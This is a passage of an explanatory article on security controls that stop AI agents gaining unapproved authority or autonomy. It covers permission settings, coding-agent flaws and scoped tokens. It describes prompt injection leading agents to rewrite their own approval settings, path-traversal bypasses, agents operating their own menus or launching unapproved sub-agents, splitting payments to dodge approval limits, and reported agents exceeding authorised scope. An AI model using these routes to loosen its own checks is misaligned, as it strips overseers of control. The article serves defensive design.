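# Security controls against unauthorised increases in an AI system's autonomy

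## What autonomy and authority consist of, and who might raise them

Security controls against unauthorised increases in autonomy keep an AI system within the limits set by the people responsible for it. They are meant to stop outsiders, users, bought-in software and the system itself from expanding what the system may do, or what it may do without asking. Most come from ordinary computer security. They matter more now because companies give AI systems the means to send emails, change records, run code and pay out money, while the limits on these actions depend on settings, passwords and software that somebody could alter.

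### How an agent acts

The core of such a system is a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on a large amount of text that takes text in and produces text. The model can act only through a harness, the ordinary software that runs its tool calls and applies permissions. A tool is a function, program or service that the model can ask the harness to run, such as a web search, an email account or a database of orders. The model, harness and tools together make up an agent. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe agents as models that work on a user's behalf "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop".

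*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes that loop step by step. The loop starts with a context containing the developer's description of the agent's job, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model runs on this context and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

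Only the harness has direct access to the order database and the bank account, so a check in the harness can stop an action that the model has requested. It also matters for security that the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the model as text in the same context.

### Authority and autonomy as sets

An agent's authority is the set of actions that its credentials and permissions allow it to carry out. (Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens with which a program proves its identity to other services.) Call this set R. Some of the actions in R may fall under an approval requirement, the rule that a given action waits until a person, or a check acting for that person, confirms it. Call those actions H. The agent's autonomy is the rest of its authority, the part it may use without a person's approval:

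autonomy = R ∖ H, that is, every action in R that is not in H.

For example, a retailer's refund agent handles complaints and can read orders, issue refunds up to £50 and issue refunds above £50, so R has three members. An employee must confirm refunds above £50 before they are issued, so H has one member. The agent's autonomy consists of reading orders and issuing refunds up to £50. The definition has to include the amounts because, if R simply contained "issue refunds", the retailer could not write a rule requiring confirmation only for refunds above £50.

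An unauthorised escalation is an increase in authority or autonomy that nobody entitled to approve it has approved. If the retailer's head of customer service has the right to set the refund limit and raises it to £100, the agent gains autonomy, but this is not an unauthorised escalation. If a customer, a supplier or the agent raises the limit to £100, it is one, even if £100 is a sensible limit.

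R grows when the agent gains an action it did not have before, for example when somebody connects a tool that changes customers' bank details or stores a manager's password where the agent can use it. Whether autonomy grows along with authority depends on how the retailer has written H. If H is a list of actions that need approval, the new action is not on it and the agent can take it without approval. If everything needs approval except a short list of exceptions, the new action starts inside H and autonomy does not change.

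H shrinks when an action no longer needs approval, for example because somebody raises the approval limit from £50 to £500 or switches confirmation off altogether. The agent can take the same actions as before, but it can take more of them without approval.

Some attacks change neither the agent's authority nor its autonomy. Suppose a customer writes to the refund agent, quotes a stranger's order number, complains that the parcel never came and asks for £40 to go to his own card. The agent pays. The payment was within its authority and its autonomy, and no setting changed. Strictly speaking, the escalation is the customer's, because he used the agent to exercise rights he does not hold.

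This difference determines which controls work. Changing R or H means changing a setting, a credential or a piece of software, so the retailer can lock these, require a second person's consent to change them, and compare their current state with the approved one. When somebody borrows the agent's rights, no setting changes, so the retailer has to check each action as it happens, including whose request led to it.

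### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more rights than its requester and is led to use those rights on the requester's behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company had given it a licence to write files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and allowed the write, and the output replaced the billing records.

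Nobody had changed the compiler's rights after the company granted the licence. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one applied to a given write. He finds the obvious repairs inadequate. A ban on output to the system directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive file names would need revision whenever someone added a file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

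Hardy recommends using capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not give the compiler one. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalent is a refund tool that uses the customer's own login, so it can reach only that customer's orders, whatever order number appears in the conversation.

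### Prompt injection

An agent built on a language model is unusually easy to turn into a confused deputy. Hardy's compiler treated the user's file name only as a file name, whereas any part of a model's context can affect what the model does next. Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent news. The search returns an attacker's page with a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, and the agent, which can also run commands on the user's computer, carries it out. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a missing separation between instructions and data. Conventional computers can enforce that separation by marking parts of memory as data that the processor must never execute, but a model's context has no comparable mechanism. They also describe attacks without a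 hidden instruction, such as when a user asks the agent to find and follow an installation guide and it finds the attacker's guide.

An agent cannot ignore every instruction that does not come from its user. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation has to change what the agent does, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. They consider distinguishing useful instructions from harmful ones an open research problem.

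Kim and colleagues call the result of such attacks privilege escalation. The term fits the attacker, who gets something done that he had no right to do, but the system's R and H have not yet changed. They may change next. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a flaw in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, which could edit its own configuration file. Injected text could lead Amp to use that ability to make lasting changes to its settings. It could add commands to the list that ran without approval, which shrinks H, or connect a server under the attacker's control, which can enlarge R.

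### Principals, least privilege and the reference monitor

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines who may do what to which object. The "who" is a principal, meaning a person, program or agent that has its own rights and under whose name actions are recorded. A principal is, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "the unit of accountability", so it matters whether an agent is a principal in its own right. If the refund agent logs in with an employee's account, the system has one principal where it should have two. R then includes everything the employee may do, and nobody can tell from the log which refunds the employee made and which the agent made.

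Least privilege, which also goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, requires that a principal hold only the rights its current task needs. While the refund agent deals with one complaint, it needs to read only that customer's orders, so a retailer that follows the principle gives it access to those and not to the whole database. A small R limits the rights that anyone else can exercise through the agent, even after an injection has succeeded.

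Current practice still falls short of this. Kim and colleagues found that agents by default ran as a single principal with full access to every tool and all the data at any time. Part of the reason is convenience, but Christodorescu and colleagues identify a harder problem. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's job depends on what the user asks for. A request to comment on one entry in a bug tracker requires write access to one comment box. A follow-up request to summarise the entry requires different rights, and by then the agent's context may contain text from strangers. A person or a system has to derive the right R for each task from the user's request.

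Rights also need a mechanism to enforce them. The classic one is the reference monitor, which stands between principals and the things they want to use and approves or rejects every request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *general reference monitor concept* cites Anderson's (1972) report to the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, as one of its sources. NIST's current catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, requires the monitor to be tamperproof, invoked every time, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

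Anderson's account of testing helps explain why the mechanism has to be small. By then, teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. He wrote that if a team had failed, the system's security would still have been unknown, because a test can reveal flaws but cannot establish that none are left. Confidence has to come from examining the mechanism, and nobody can fully examine millions of lines of code.

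A language model meets none of these conditions well, which is the main argument for putting the decisive checks in the harness or further out. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a monitor that rejects forbidden requests 99% of the time. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would get past it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers do better because they can search for wordings that work. Training a model to refuse is a poor substitute for a monitor, but it is still worth doing because it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the monitor.

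### Who might attempt an increase

The people and programs that might try to widen an agent's authority or autonomy differ mainly in the access they start with. An outsider has no account with the retailer, so he has to steal a credential, find an interface left open, or plant text where the agent will read it.

An ordinary user has legitimate access but wants more than it allows. For example, a customer may want a larger refund, or a shop assistant may want the approval step removed. Anderson's panel regarded the threat from such users as the great unsolved problem of its day. The defences of 1972 put a barrier around a computer and its users together, so they did not stop a user inside the barrier from altering the operating system to "by-pass or suspend security controls".

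The owner of a car, phone or household robot that runs the agent is even better placed to lift its limits, because they have the hardware, as much time as they need and often the ability to replace the software. They may be entitled to use the device but not to lift a limit set by the manufacturer or the law, such as a check that the driver is watching the road.

Third-party components are tools, plug-ins and libraries that somebody else wrote. A malicious or compromised one is inside the system from the beginning, and its output goes straight into the model's context. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies of four allied countries, gives the example of an attacker who gains a purchasing agent's excessive rights through one compromised low-risk tool. Another agent can do similar damage by sending a message. If the refund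 agent accepts tasks from a scheduling agent, a false statement that a manager has already approved the payment may be enough to trigger it.

Finally, the agent itself may raise them, even without hostile intention. An agent that meets an obstacle during its task may find a way round it, for example by using a password it found in a file, or by splitting a £200 refund into four of £50 so that none needs approval. (The split changes neither R nor H. It exploits a limit that was set per refund but not per order.) Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, raise the more worrying possibility that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could gradually lead an inattentive user into approving risky actions. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported cases in which their own agents had acted outside the scope that staff had authorised. The cause matters less for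 designing a permission system than for training models, because a setting that the agent cannot edit holds against both planted instructions and the agent's own plans.

### Why a named level of autonomy is not enough

Public discussions of autonomy usually divide it into levels. The best-known scale is SAE J3016, for driving automation, which goes from level 0, where the driver does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself wherever a person could. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites it as evidence that regulation and industry practice can be based on such scales. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They range from the user directing the work while the agent helps on demand, to the user watching the agent with an emergency off-switch available.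 The refund agent is at level 4, where the user steps in only to clear a blockage or approve a consequential action.

Both scales rank systems by how much they leave to a human. For a car, that is a good part of what one needs to know, because the actions (steering, braking and accelerating) are the same at every level. An agent has no such fixed set of actions, and its R depends on its tools and credentials. Feng and colleagues deliberately exclude the range of an agent's tools from their levels and treat it separately, as "agency". On their account, an agent that has only a calculator and runs it all day unsupervised may be highly autonomous, but its R ∖ H is tiny and harmless. A level records roughly how much of its authority an agent can use without approval, and for security one also has to know what that authority contains.

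The same level number can also mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, includes one scale on which level 3 means co-equal collaboration between human and AI, and another, by Feng and colleagues, on which a level 3 agent takes the initiative over long stretches of work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to what a permission system can use, because it defines autonomy separately from permission. At its level A2, every consequential action needs approval or an equivalent confirmation. At A3, the agent acts alone "within a bounded authority envelope", which somebody still has to specify.

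When the harness receives a request to refund £180 on an order, it has to allow the request, refuse it or ask a person. "Level 4" doesn't determine which, because it requires approval for consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. Once the retailer has written down R and H, the harness can look up the answer. The refund is in both, so an employee has to confirm it. Feng and colleagues' own illustration of level 4 includes an H, since the user lists the actions that will require approval before work begins.

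Writing down R and H also makes it easier to see when a level is out of date. Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, but accept that a certificate would lapse if the agent's tools or environment changed. Adding a tool that can alter a database would be enough to make it lapse. If the retailer gives its refund agent such a tool, it enlarges R and has to decide again what belongs in H.

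## Protecting the settings that decide what runs without approval

A harness checks stored rules to determine whether an action needs approval, so anyone who can change those rules can change the agent's autonomy. Coding agents are the best-documented case. Their settings are usually stored in ordinary files on the computer where the agent works, and their vendors publish both the rules for those files and the flaws that outsiders find in them.

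### One command through a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When a developer asks it to repair a failing test, the model may request a shell command (text that tells the operating system to run a program) to install a software package. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. An instruction in the prompt that changes what the model attempts therefore doesn't change what Claude Code allows.

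The harness compares the command with rules that the developer or an employer has written. A deny rule blocks matching actions, an ask rule requires confirmation, and an allow rule lets them run without it. The permission mode sets the baseline for the whole session and covers most actions that the rules don't. In the software kit that other companies use to build agents on Claude, Anthropic applies deny rules first, then the mode, then allow rules, and finally a function, supplied by the company, that decides or asks a person. If the mode came before the deny rules, the most permissive mode would approve a forbidden command before the harness reached the rule against it.

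Anthropic currently offers six modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The acceptEdits mode lets it edit files inside the project folder without asking. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the developer accepts a written plan. The dontAsk mode blocks any action that would have needed approval, which suits unattended runs. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. The bypassPermissions mode skips nearly every prompt and check, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments.

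Switching between these modes mainly changes H, the set of actions that need approval. The install command is in H in Manual mode but not in bypassPermissions, so changing one value in a settings file can remove almost everything from H. Auto mode is less clear-cut because a classifier checks the command on the developer's behalf. The command still needs approval, so it stays in H, but the protection depends on how accurate the classifier is.

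### Which file overrides which

Claude Code reads settings from five levels. Where two levels set the same value, the higher one normally wins.

| Rank | Level | Where the settings are | Who normally writes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managed | System folder, device-management profile or Anthropic's servers | The organisation's administrator |
| 2 | Command line | The command that starts the session | Whoever starts the session |
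| 3 | Project local | A private file in the project folder | The developer, and Claude Code when the developer picks "don't ask again" |
| 4 | Shared project | A file in the project's repository | Anyone who can commit to the repository |
| 5 | User | A file in the developer's home folder | The developer, and Claude Code when the developer changes an option in its menu |

This order lets a team's choices override personal preferences within a project. It also lets a downloaded project's settings file override the developer's own, so a stranger could publish a project with permissive settings. To limit this risk, Anthropic prevents project files from switching on auto mode or bypassPermissions, although before version 2.1.257 any settings file could switch on bypassPermissions. Allow rules in the shared file take effect only after the developer has marked the folder as trusted, while deny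 and ask rules apply immediately.

With allow lists, unlike single values, Claude Code combines the entries from all the files, so an entry in any one file can count. When a developer picks "don't ask again" at a prompt, Claude Code writes a standing allow rule into the private project file, so one careless click can shrink H for every later session in that project.

A syntax error as small as a misplaced comma can also remove a restriction. If the error is in a user or project file, Claude Code warns the developer at the start of an interactive session, but an unattended run shows no dialog and continues without the file and any deny rules in it. When managed settings contain invalid entries, Claude Code still enforces the valid ones and replaces some of the invalid ones with a stricter value.

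### A system must not be able to write what governs it

The main rule for all these files is that a system must not be able to write what governs it. An agent breaks the rule if it may edit project files freely and its harness takes approval settings from one of them. That was the situation in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, when Microsoft published the flaw CVE-2025-53773 in August 2025. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws.)

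MITRE's catalogue entry *CVE-2025-53773* describes a flaw that lets an unauthorised attacker run code on the victim's computer, and gives Microsoft's severity score of 7.8 out of 10. The entry of the same name in the security company Wiz's database traces the flaw to Copilot's ability to change project files without the user's approval. One of those files held the project's settings for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, including one that could switch off confirmations.

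As with the coding agent Amp, planted text could lead the agent to loosen its own settings. The edit needed no approval because the harness treated the settings file like any other project file, and once the harness had read the new setting, it stopped requiring approval for commands. The edit emptied H but left R unchanged, since the agent could already run commands. If any action in R ∖ H can empty H, the agent's real autonomy is all of R, whatever the initial settings. Any action that can shrink H must therefore be in H or outside R.

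In the same month, GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* warned more generally that planted text could expose access tokens and confidential files or cause code to run without consent. According to the technology news site The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that tools that ran without confirmation because they seemed harmless could also do damage. For instance, a tool for testing local websites could load an outside site and pass it a token. VS Code now requires the user to confirm whenever an operation reads or writes files outside the workspace, the folder that holds the open project.

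That confirmation does not protect the settings file, which is inside the workspace. The fix for CVE-2025-53773 added a separate confirmation before the agent edits sensitive files, but it soon needed fixes too. In November 2025 Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62449* described a path traversal flaw in the Copilot Chat extension that let an attacker bypass VS Code's protection of sensitive files. Path traversal works because many different paths can lead to the same file, by going up and down through folders on the way. A check that compares the text of the path with a list can therefore miss a sensitive file. The check has to work out which file the path leads to and compare that file with the list. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 0.32.5 of the extension.

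A second advisory that month, Microsoft's *CVE-2025-62453 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability*, also required customers to act. A protection that covers only changes to existing settings files fails if the agent can create a missing one that the harness then reads. Claude Code, for example, loads a settings file that appears during a session.

### Why a list of protected files keeps growing

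Claude Code also has a list of protected paths, covering twelve folders and more than thirty files. An allow rule in a settings file cannot pre-approve writing to them. Only a few contain Claude Code's own settings. Most, such as shell startup files and package manager configuration, belong to other programs that run something when they start. An agent that could write there could leave a command for another program to run later, outside the control of Claude Code's permissions.

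A complete list would have to include every file that any program on the computer treats as instructions, and it would be out of date as soon as the developer installed a new tool. Some entries depend on the session. Claude Code also protects a settings file that the developer names on the command line and, if a settings file is a link, the file it points to.

An agent can also loosen the controls without editing files, by sending keystrokes to its own terminal window to operate its own menus or by launching a second agent with approvals switched off. Anthropic's classifier has rules against both, but each rule covers only one method, which someone had to think of before writing the rule.

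In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged of the security company Novee Security described testing coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. He said each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole he had reported, but he could also tell from it where the boundary now lay and where to look next. OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, with its own list of protected paths. In workflows whose stages shared a folder, one stage could leave material that the next accepted as trusted.

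A list of forbidden files is still worth having because it blocks the known routes, but it is safer for the operating system to let the agent write only to a few named folders. A new tool's configuration file outside those folders is then protected without being added to a list. Anthropic similarly advises that its check for commands that delete important folders can miss some commands and does not replace a control in the operating system.

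### Settings outside the agent's reach

Approval settings are best kept where the agent's account cannot edit them. On 17 June 2026, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* announced a setting that lets an organisation remove the option to skip permission prompts in VS Code and in Copilot's command-line version. An administrator puts the setting in a repository the organisation owns, and Copilot fetches it for every user licensed through the organisation's enterprise account. An agent cannot restore the option by writing to the project it is working on. The protection depends on who can write to the organisation's repository, so an organisation may want a second person to approve changes there.

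Claude Code has a managed setting with the same name and effect, and others that disable auto mode or make Claude Code ignore permission rules from lower levels. User and project files cannot override managed settings, except in a few cases where a lower level sets a stricter value. Accepting a setting that can only tighten restrictions carries no risk of escalation, whoever supplies it.

Whether an agent can change managed settings depends on the account it runs under. An agent with administrator rights can edit settings in a system folder. As a further safeguard, Claude Code on Linux and macOS refuses to start in bypassPermissions mode under the administrator account unless it recognises a sandbox. On Windows, an ordinary user can edit one of the locations for managed settings, so Claude Code ranks that location last and ignores it when an administrator's settings are present. Settings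 from Anthropic's servers also need local protection because they leave a copy on the developer's computer, and Anthropic has put that copy on its list of protected files.

### Enforcing the setting when the action runs

These protections don't help if the harness fails to apply the setting. In 2026 Google published an advisory, GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g, for its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, with a severity of 10.0, the highest possible. It included a finding by Meged, who had used the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for automated workflows that process untrusted input. According to Help Net Security, the harness did not enforce one of the operator's restrictions at the point of execution. An attacker did not need to change the setting, so comparing the settings file with the approved version would not have revealed the problem.

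NIST's condition that a reference monitor be invoked every time applies here. Meged adds that a harness should check again at the point of use instead of relying on an earlier label. For example, a command that only reads a file is correctly labelled "read-only", but if a later step posts its output on a public page, the two steps together publish the file. An operator can test whether a restriction works by requesting the forbidden action in a test system, and should repeat the test after every update.

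Anthropic documents a smaller gap of this sort in a feature called Code Mode, in which the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs but does not review the calls inside it. Deny rules can still block a call, though Anthropic warns that the agent can run shell commands in forms that the rules do not match.

### Tying an approval to one action

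Even when the harness correctly asks a person for approval, the answer is useful only if the person can tell what they are approving. For the employee who supervises the refund agent, the prompt has to show the order, the amount and the card that will receive the money, not just "Allow a refund?", because an ordinary-looking £180 refund may be going to a stranger. A shell command can similarly obscure its target if it contains a variable, a placeholder that the computer fills in only when the command runs. Anthropic's classifier blocks certain forced deletions whose target is a variable it cannot resolve, and lifts the block once the command includes the exact path.

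The harness must then run the same request it showed for approval. A simple way to ensure this is to store the exact request with the approval, compare it with the request about to run, and ask again if they differ. Other software can change a request between approval and execution. For example, Claude Code lets developers add hooks, small programs that run before or after a tool call and can alter its input. If a hook alters a call after the review, Claude Code can deny the call. Claude Code also discards some of the classifier's pending verdicts if the developer switches modes while the classifier is checking a call.

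An approval should also end with the action it covers. In auto mode, a developer can clear some blocks by typing a message that names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) doesn't clear a block unless the developer also names the branch. The approval then covers one action unless the developer has made it a standing one. Prohibitions typed into the conversation are less dependable, because the classifier rereads them from the transcript each time and they can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a developer needs a guarantee.

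Finally, the agent must not be able to give the approval itself. If the retailer's employees approved refunds by writing "approved" in a chat channel where the agent can also post, the agent could approve its own refunds. The confirmation has to come through an interface that only the employee's login can open. In Claude Code, the agent's own judgement that a condition has been met does not lift a developer's prohibition, and by default the classifier stops the agent from approving its own proposed code changes. Some tools are also marked as needing an answer from the user, and an allow rule cannot replace that answer.

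### How carefully people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures do not prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are more telling. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode.

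To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention as approval requests accumulate is called approval fatigue.

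Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only 6 that it had allowed, so having them review the commands it allowed would have raised the share stopped from 89% to about 90%. This comparison probably overstates the classifier's advantage. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating a feature that it was about to make the default. A developer looking after a live database may read more carefully, though the drop from 17% to 5% is a reason to doubt that they would stay careful all day.

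### Classifiers that approve in a person's place

Auto mode sends the classifier the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's prose, so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also leaves out tool results, because they may contain planted instructions. If the agent reads a malicious file and then tries to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the attempt to send them, which the developer never requested, but not the file's contents. These omissions also remove some useful context. When the agent names a job to delete, for example, the classifier may lack the information to distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up.

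As Anthropic first described it, the check has two stages. A fast stage makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the fast one has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. Adding the slower stage also let more dangerous actions through. The share rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

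A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

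Such a miss rate is more serious when an AI system can try repeatedly, as in the example of the imagined monitor that was right 99% of the time. Auto mode limits repeated attempts by returning to manual prompts after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. An unattended run may have nobody to answer those prompts. Anthropic originally wrote that the harness ends such a run at the limit, but according to its current documentation, the run continues and each blocked action is still refused.

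Anthropic later tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of that measurement used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so it is less likely that the company had only fixed the classifier for the examples it was given.

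Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each combination of model and mode. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which also checks actions automatically. But the average success rate against Anthropic's models was only 0.09% in bypassPermissions mode, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and the result provides little evidence about the classifier. The Codex figures are better evidence of what a reviewer adds, because the success rate fell by roughly two thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

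### How many prompts to keep

In August 2025, after finding the weaknesses in VS Code, Stepankin thought that better models might eventually need fewer confirmations, but that users still had to monitor the models' actions carefully. A year later Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans, and it has since extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. The argument for the change is that users have limited attention, so someone who confirms hundreds of trivial commands will probably confirm the dangerous one too, and may switch the prompts off altogether.

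Some evidence comes from use outside the laboratory. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have chosen differently for riskier work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because of a design preference rather than a safety concern, but a rejection at least indicates that they read the plan.

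The risk from wrong approvals depends on how much damage one could do. A 17% miss rate may be tolerable when the developer can undo the result from a backup, but it is far too high for deleting a production database. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure. In Claude Code, an ask rule can require a person's approval for these changes while auto mode handles everything else.

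The retailer's £50 limit divides refunds in the same way. A mistake below the limit is small and will show up in the accounts, and an employee will read larger refunds more carefully if only a few arrive each day. The agent should have no means of changing the limit, so that a busy employee doesn't have to catch a request to change it.

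## Identities, credentials and delegation that cannot widen authority

An agent's authority depends on the credentials it presents, and a service such as the retailer's refund system often has no other basis for deciding whether to accept a request. The retailer could therefore lock every approval setting and still give its refund agent too much power by letting it log in with the wrong account.

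### Whose credentials the agent uses

The quickest arrangement to set up is a shared service account, which is an account for software rather than a person. Suppose the retailer's nightly accounting job and its call-centre software both log in as "refunds-service". The account needs the rights of both programs, so an agent that also uses it gets rights that only the accounting job needs. The log records every action under "refunds-service", so it doesn't show which program acted. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that several agents share or that organisations never change. The thief's actions then appear in the log as those of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

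Another option is to give the agent the credentials of the person it works for. Its authority then cannot exceed that person's, but, as with the shared principal described earlier, the agent has more rights than it needs and the log doesn't distinguish its actions from the person's. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and that developers like to run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. It argues that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they cannot later deny it.

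NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) also proposes making each agent's identity short-lived. Within a company, the existing framework SPIFFE can issue cryptographic identities to running programs, and its companion software, SPIRE, helps verify what a program is. With these, an agent doesn't need a permanent password stored in a file.

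A separate identity for the agent makes the log more accurate but doesn't stop users from using the agent's permissions to exceed their own. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. To refuse the deletion, the system would have had to identify the employee as well as the agent.

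### What a scoped token contains

An access token, a piece of data that a program presents with its requests, can supply both names. In the common format used here, the server that issues the token signs it. Many online services issue such tokens using the OAuth standard. A scoped token permits only the actions listed in it.

Suppose a junior clerk asks the refund agent to deal with a broken kettle, order 4471. The harness obtains this token at 14:00 and presents it to the refund service:

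| Field | Value in the example | What the refund service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The retailer's authorisation server | The signature matches the key of a server it trusts |
| Subject, the user acted for | The junior clerk | She is still an employee with refund rights |
| Actor | The refund agent | The retailer allows this agent to act for staff |
| Audience | The refund service | The token is meant for this service |
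| Scope | Read order 4471 and refund up to £20 on it | The request is within these limits |
| Expiry | 14:10 | The time has not passed |

The service checks the signature first, because without a valid signature anyone could have written the other fields. The audience field stops somebody from using a token meant for the stock database to pay out money. The service has to repeat the checks for every request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if the service checks only when the agent starts up, an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that is no longer valid.

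Older OAuth scopes tend to be coarse, such as "may write refunds", and couldn't express a limit of £20 on one order. NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing specifications don't consistently represent who acts for whom. His draft separates the registered client software, the principal who authorises the action and the actor who carries it out. It is an individual proposal, and the version of 30 April 2026 was set to expire on 1 November.

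A valid signature proves that the retailer's server issued the token, but not that the sender is the agent named in it. Anyone who obtains an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A further standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), ties the token to a secret key. The harness uses the key to produce a fresh proof for each request, so a thief needs the key as well as the token. *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, keeps the key in the harness and never gives it to the model, so planted text cannot make the model reveal it.

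Silverlock explains that a DPoP proof covers a request's address and type, but not its contents. If the refund amount is in the contents, changing it from £20 to £200 leaves the proof valid. The refund service therefore has to compare the amount with the token's scope, and the harness has to send exactly the request it authorised.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, considers 100 agents that finish their tasks in two minutes but hold tokens valid for 15, so each token remains usable for 13 minutes after its task ends. At 1,000 rounds a day, it calculates 21,666 hours of unnecessary exposure. Only 720 two-minute rounds fit into a day, which would reduce the total to a still large 15,600 hours. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

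### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

When the clerk signs in at the start of her shift, she receives a token that covers all her work. The agent should not get that token. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines how a program can trade one token for another.

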